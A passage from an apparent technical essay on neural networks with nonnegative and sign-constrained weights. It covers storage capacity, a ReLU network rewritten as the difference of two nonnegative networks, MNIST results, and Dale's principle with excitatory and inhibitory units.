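|---|---|
| Fixed signs, or random cuts before learning | 1.00 |
| No small nonzero weights allowed, signs free | 1.82 |
| Best choice of which weights to keep, signs free | 1.86 |

Making weights sparse with a sign constraint sacrifices a lot of capability. In a test on handwritten digits, banning small weights left neurons with only 15 percent of the connections, yet they were as accurate as the unconstrained neurons.

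### Storage that noise can destroy

Nonnegative weights also make stored patterns more fragile. Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity*, analysed a neuron with a positive threshold, nonnegative inputs and weights of fixed sign. The neuron's capacity is zero if all the weights are negative, rises to 1 as the share of positive weights increases, and stays at 1 even if all the weights are positive.

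With only positive weights, however, the sums for "yes" and "no" patterns are very close. Every random pattern activates many inputs, so with N inputs each weight has to be of order 1/N to keep the sum near the threshold. The sums then differ between patterns by only about 1/√N of the threshold, or roughly 1 percent with 10,000 inputs. Noise added after the summation can easily hide this difference. Larger weights would increase the difference, but they would also push every sum far above the threshold unless negative weights cancelled the part that all patterns share. Artificial networks usually have much less internal noise than brains, so the small difference is probably less of a problem for them.

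A neuron can also store more while its weights stay nonnegative. In *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons*, Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2024) divided a neuron's inputs among many branches, each with its own activation function, and summed the branches' outputs. The trainable weights were nonnegative, and fixed thresholds stood in for inhibition. The estimated capacity rose above 1 for every nonlinear activation function they tried. The gain grew logarithmically with the branch thresholds for ReLU and linearly for functions that level off.

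Many weights in this model were zero, as in the ordinary perceptron. Each branch has its own inputs, but its weights are still shared across many patterns, so the extra storage doesn't require each weight to have a separate function.

### Two nonnegative networks and one subtraction

Softmax linear units cost language models performance until LayerNorm let the suppressed features back in. Restoring the functions that nonnegative weights rule out could bring back shared coding in the same way. The clearest case is a method for rewriting any trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with nonnegative weights, which Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use to explain image classifiers. It relies on the identity

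ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Each layer's weight matrix W is split into its positive part W⁺ and the sizes of its negative entries W⁻, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. Two lists of numbers, p and q, replace the activations, with p − q always equal to the original activations. Leaving out biases, each layer computes

z⁺ = W⁺p + W⁻q

z⁻ = W⁻p + W⁺q

and then passes on max(z⁺, z⁻) as the new p and z⁻ as the new q. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives W(p − q), the sum that the original layer would have computed. Every weight is nonnegative and taking a maximum is both monotone and convex, so each of the two networks is too. The only subtraction comes at the very end.

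After the rewriting, features that shared neurons still share them, because p − q equals the original activations in every layer. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) becomes the pair p = max(x₁, x₂) and q = x₂, where p still responds to both features. Every ReLU network can be rewritten this way, including one full of polysemantic neurons, so nonnegative weights in both halves are not evidence that features are separate.

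Zimmermann and Loho use the two halves to draw saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. For the network VGG16, the highest point of their best map lay on the labelled object in 93.8 percent of test images, compared with 88.7 percent for the best existing method. This tests which parts of an image influence the network, and doesn't show how many features a neuron represents. The rewriting also creates a practical problem, because without subtraction the numbers keep growing from layer to layer. In VGG16 they reached about 10¹⁸ before the researchers added rescaling steps.

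### Handwritten digits under different restrictions

Zimmermann and Loho also trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits with the restrictions in place from the start. The hidden units were maxout units, which output the larger of two weighted sums. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs.

| Restriction | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.39% | 99.19% |
| Nonnegative weights after the first layer | 98.36% | 99.16% |
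| Nonnegative weights throughout | 98.30% | 98.50% |
| Difference of two unrestricted networks | 98.47% | 97.94% |
| Difference of two nonnegative networks | 98.55% | 98.06% |
| The same, with the second network seeing inverted images | 98.54% | 98.28% |

The restriction hardly reduced capability when the first layer could still have negative weights. Such a network is convex but not necessarily monotone, so it can compute XOR as |x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons respond to both inputs, so the network can again subtract one feature from another within a neuron.

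When every weight had to be nonnegative, the convolutional network's error rate nearly doubled, from 0.81 to 1.50 percent. That is still a small loss for a network that can't compute NOT. The loss may be small partly because the classifier chooses among ten scores, and comparing them does some of the subtraction. Batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's average activity, also acts like a negative bias, although the biases themselves had to be nonnegative.

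Using the difference of two networks lowered the convolutional model's accuracy even without a sign constraint, so the paired design must account for at least part of the loss. In the version with inverted images, the second network receives 1 − x, so its output falls as x rises, and subtracting it makes the score rise. Every score is monotone again but no longer has to be convex, so the model regains OR but not XOR. This version was slightly more accurate than the one with ordinary images, which can represent both OR and XOR. This suggests that classifying MNIST requires few of the functions that monotonicity rules out, and a harder task might show a larger loss of accuracy.

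### Separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons

Biological neurons generally follow Dale's principle, meaning each one either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. In an artificial network, this requires all of a neuron's outgoing weights to have the same sign. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, note that researchers usually leave this principle out because it impairs learning.

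Cornford and colleagues designed networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units that learned as well as standard networks. They set the starting weights so that inhibition centred and standardised the excitatory activity, and adjusted the size of the updates to the inhibitory units. *Learning Better with Dale's Law* extends the design to recurrent networks, which also performed well. *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks* reports that, in other recurrent models, networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can closely approximate networks without this separation.

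In principle, one inhibitory neuron per layer is enough to reproduce any ReLU network whose inputs are nonnegative. For each input to a layer, adding the size of its most negative weight to all of its weights makes them nonnegative. The inhibitory neuron sums the extra contributions and subtracts the total from every excitatory neuron, which restores the original sums. The constraint therefore doesn't prevent the network from representing the same functions, and the problem Cornford and colleagues solved was how to train it.

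The same construction brings back superposition. Earlier, subtracting ½ from every weight of the six-feature code produced three antipodal pairs. An inhibitory neuron that receives a weight of ½ from every feature can do that subtraction. Someone who inspected only the excitatory weights would see three features on each neuron and miss the negative effect of the other three.
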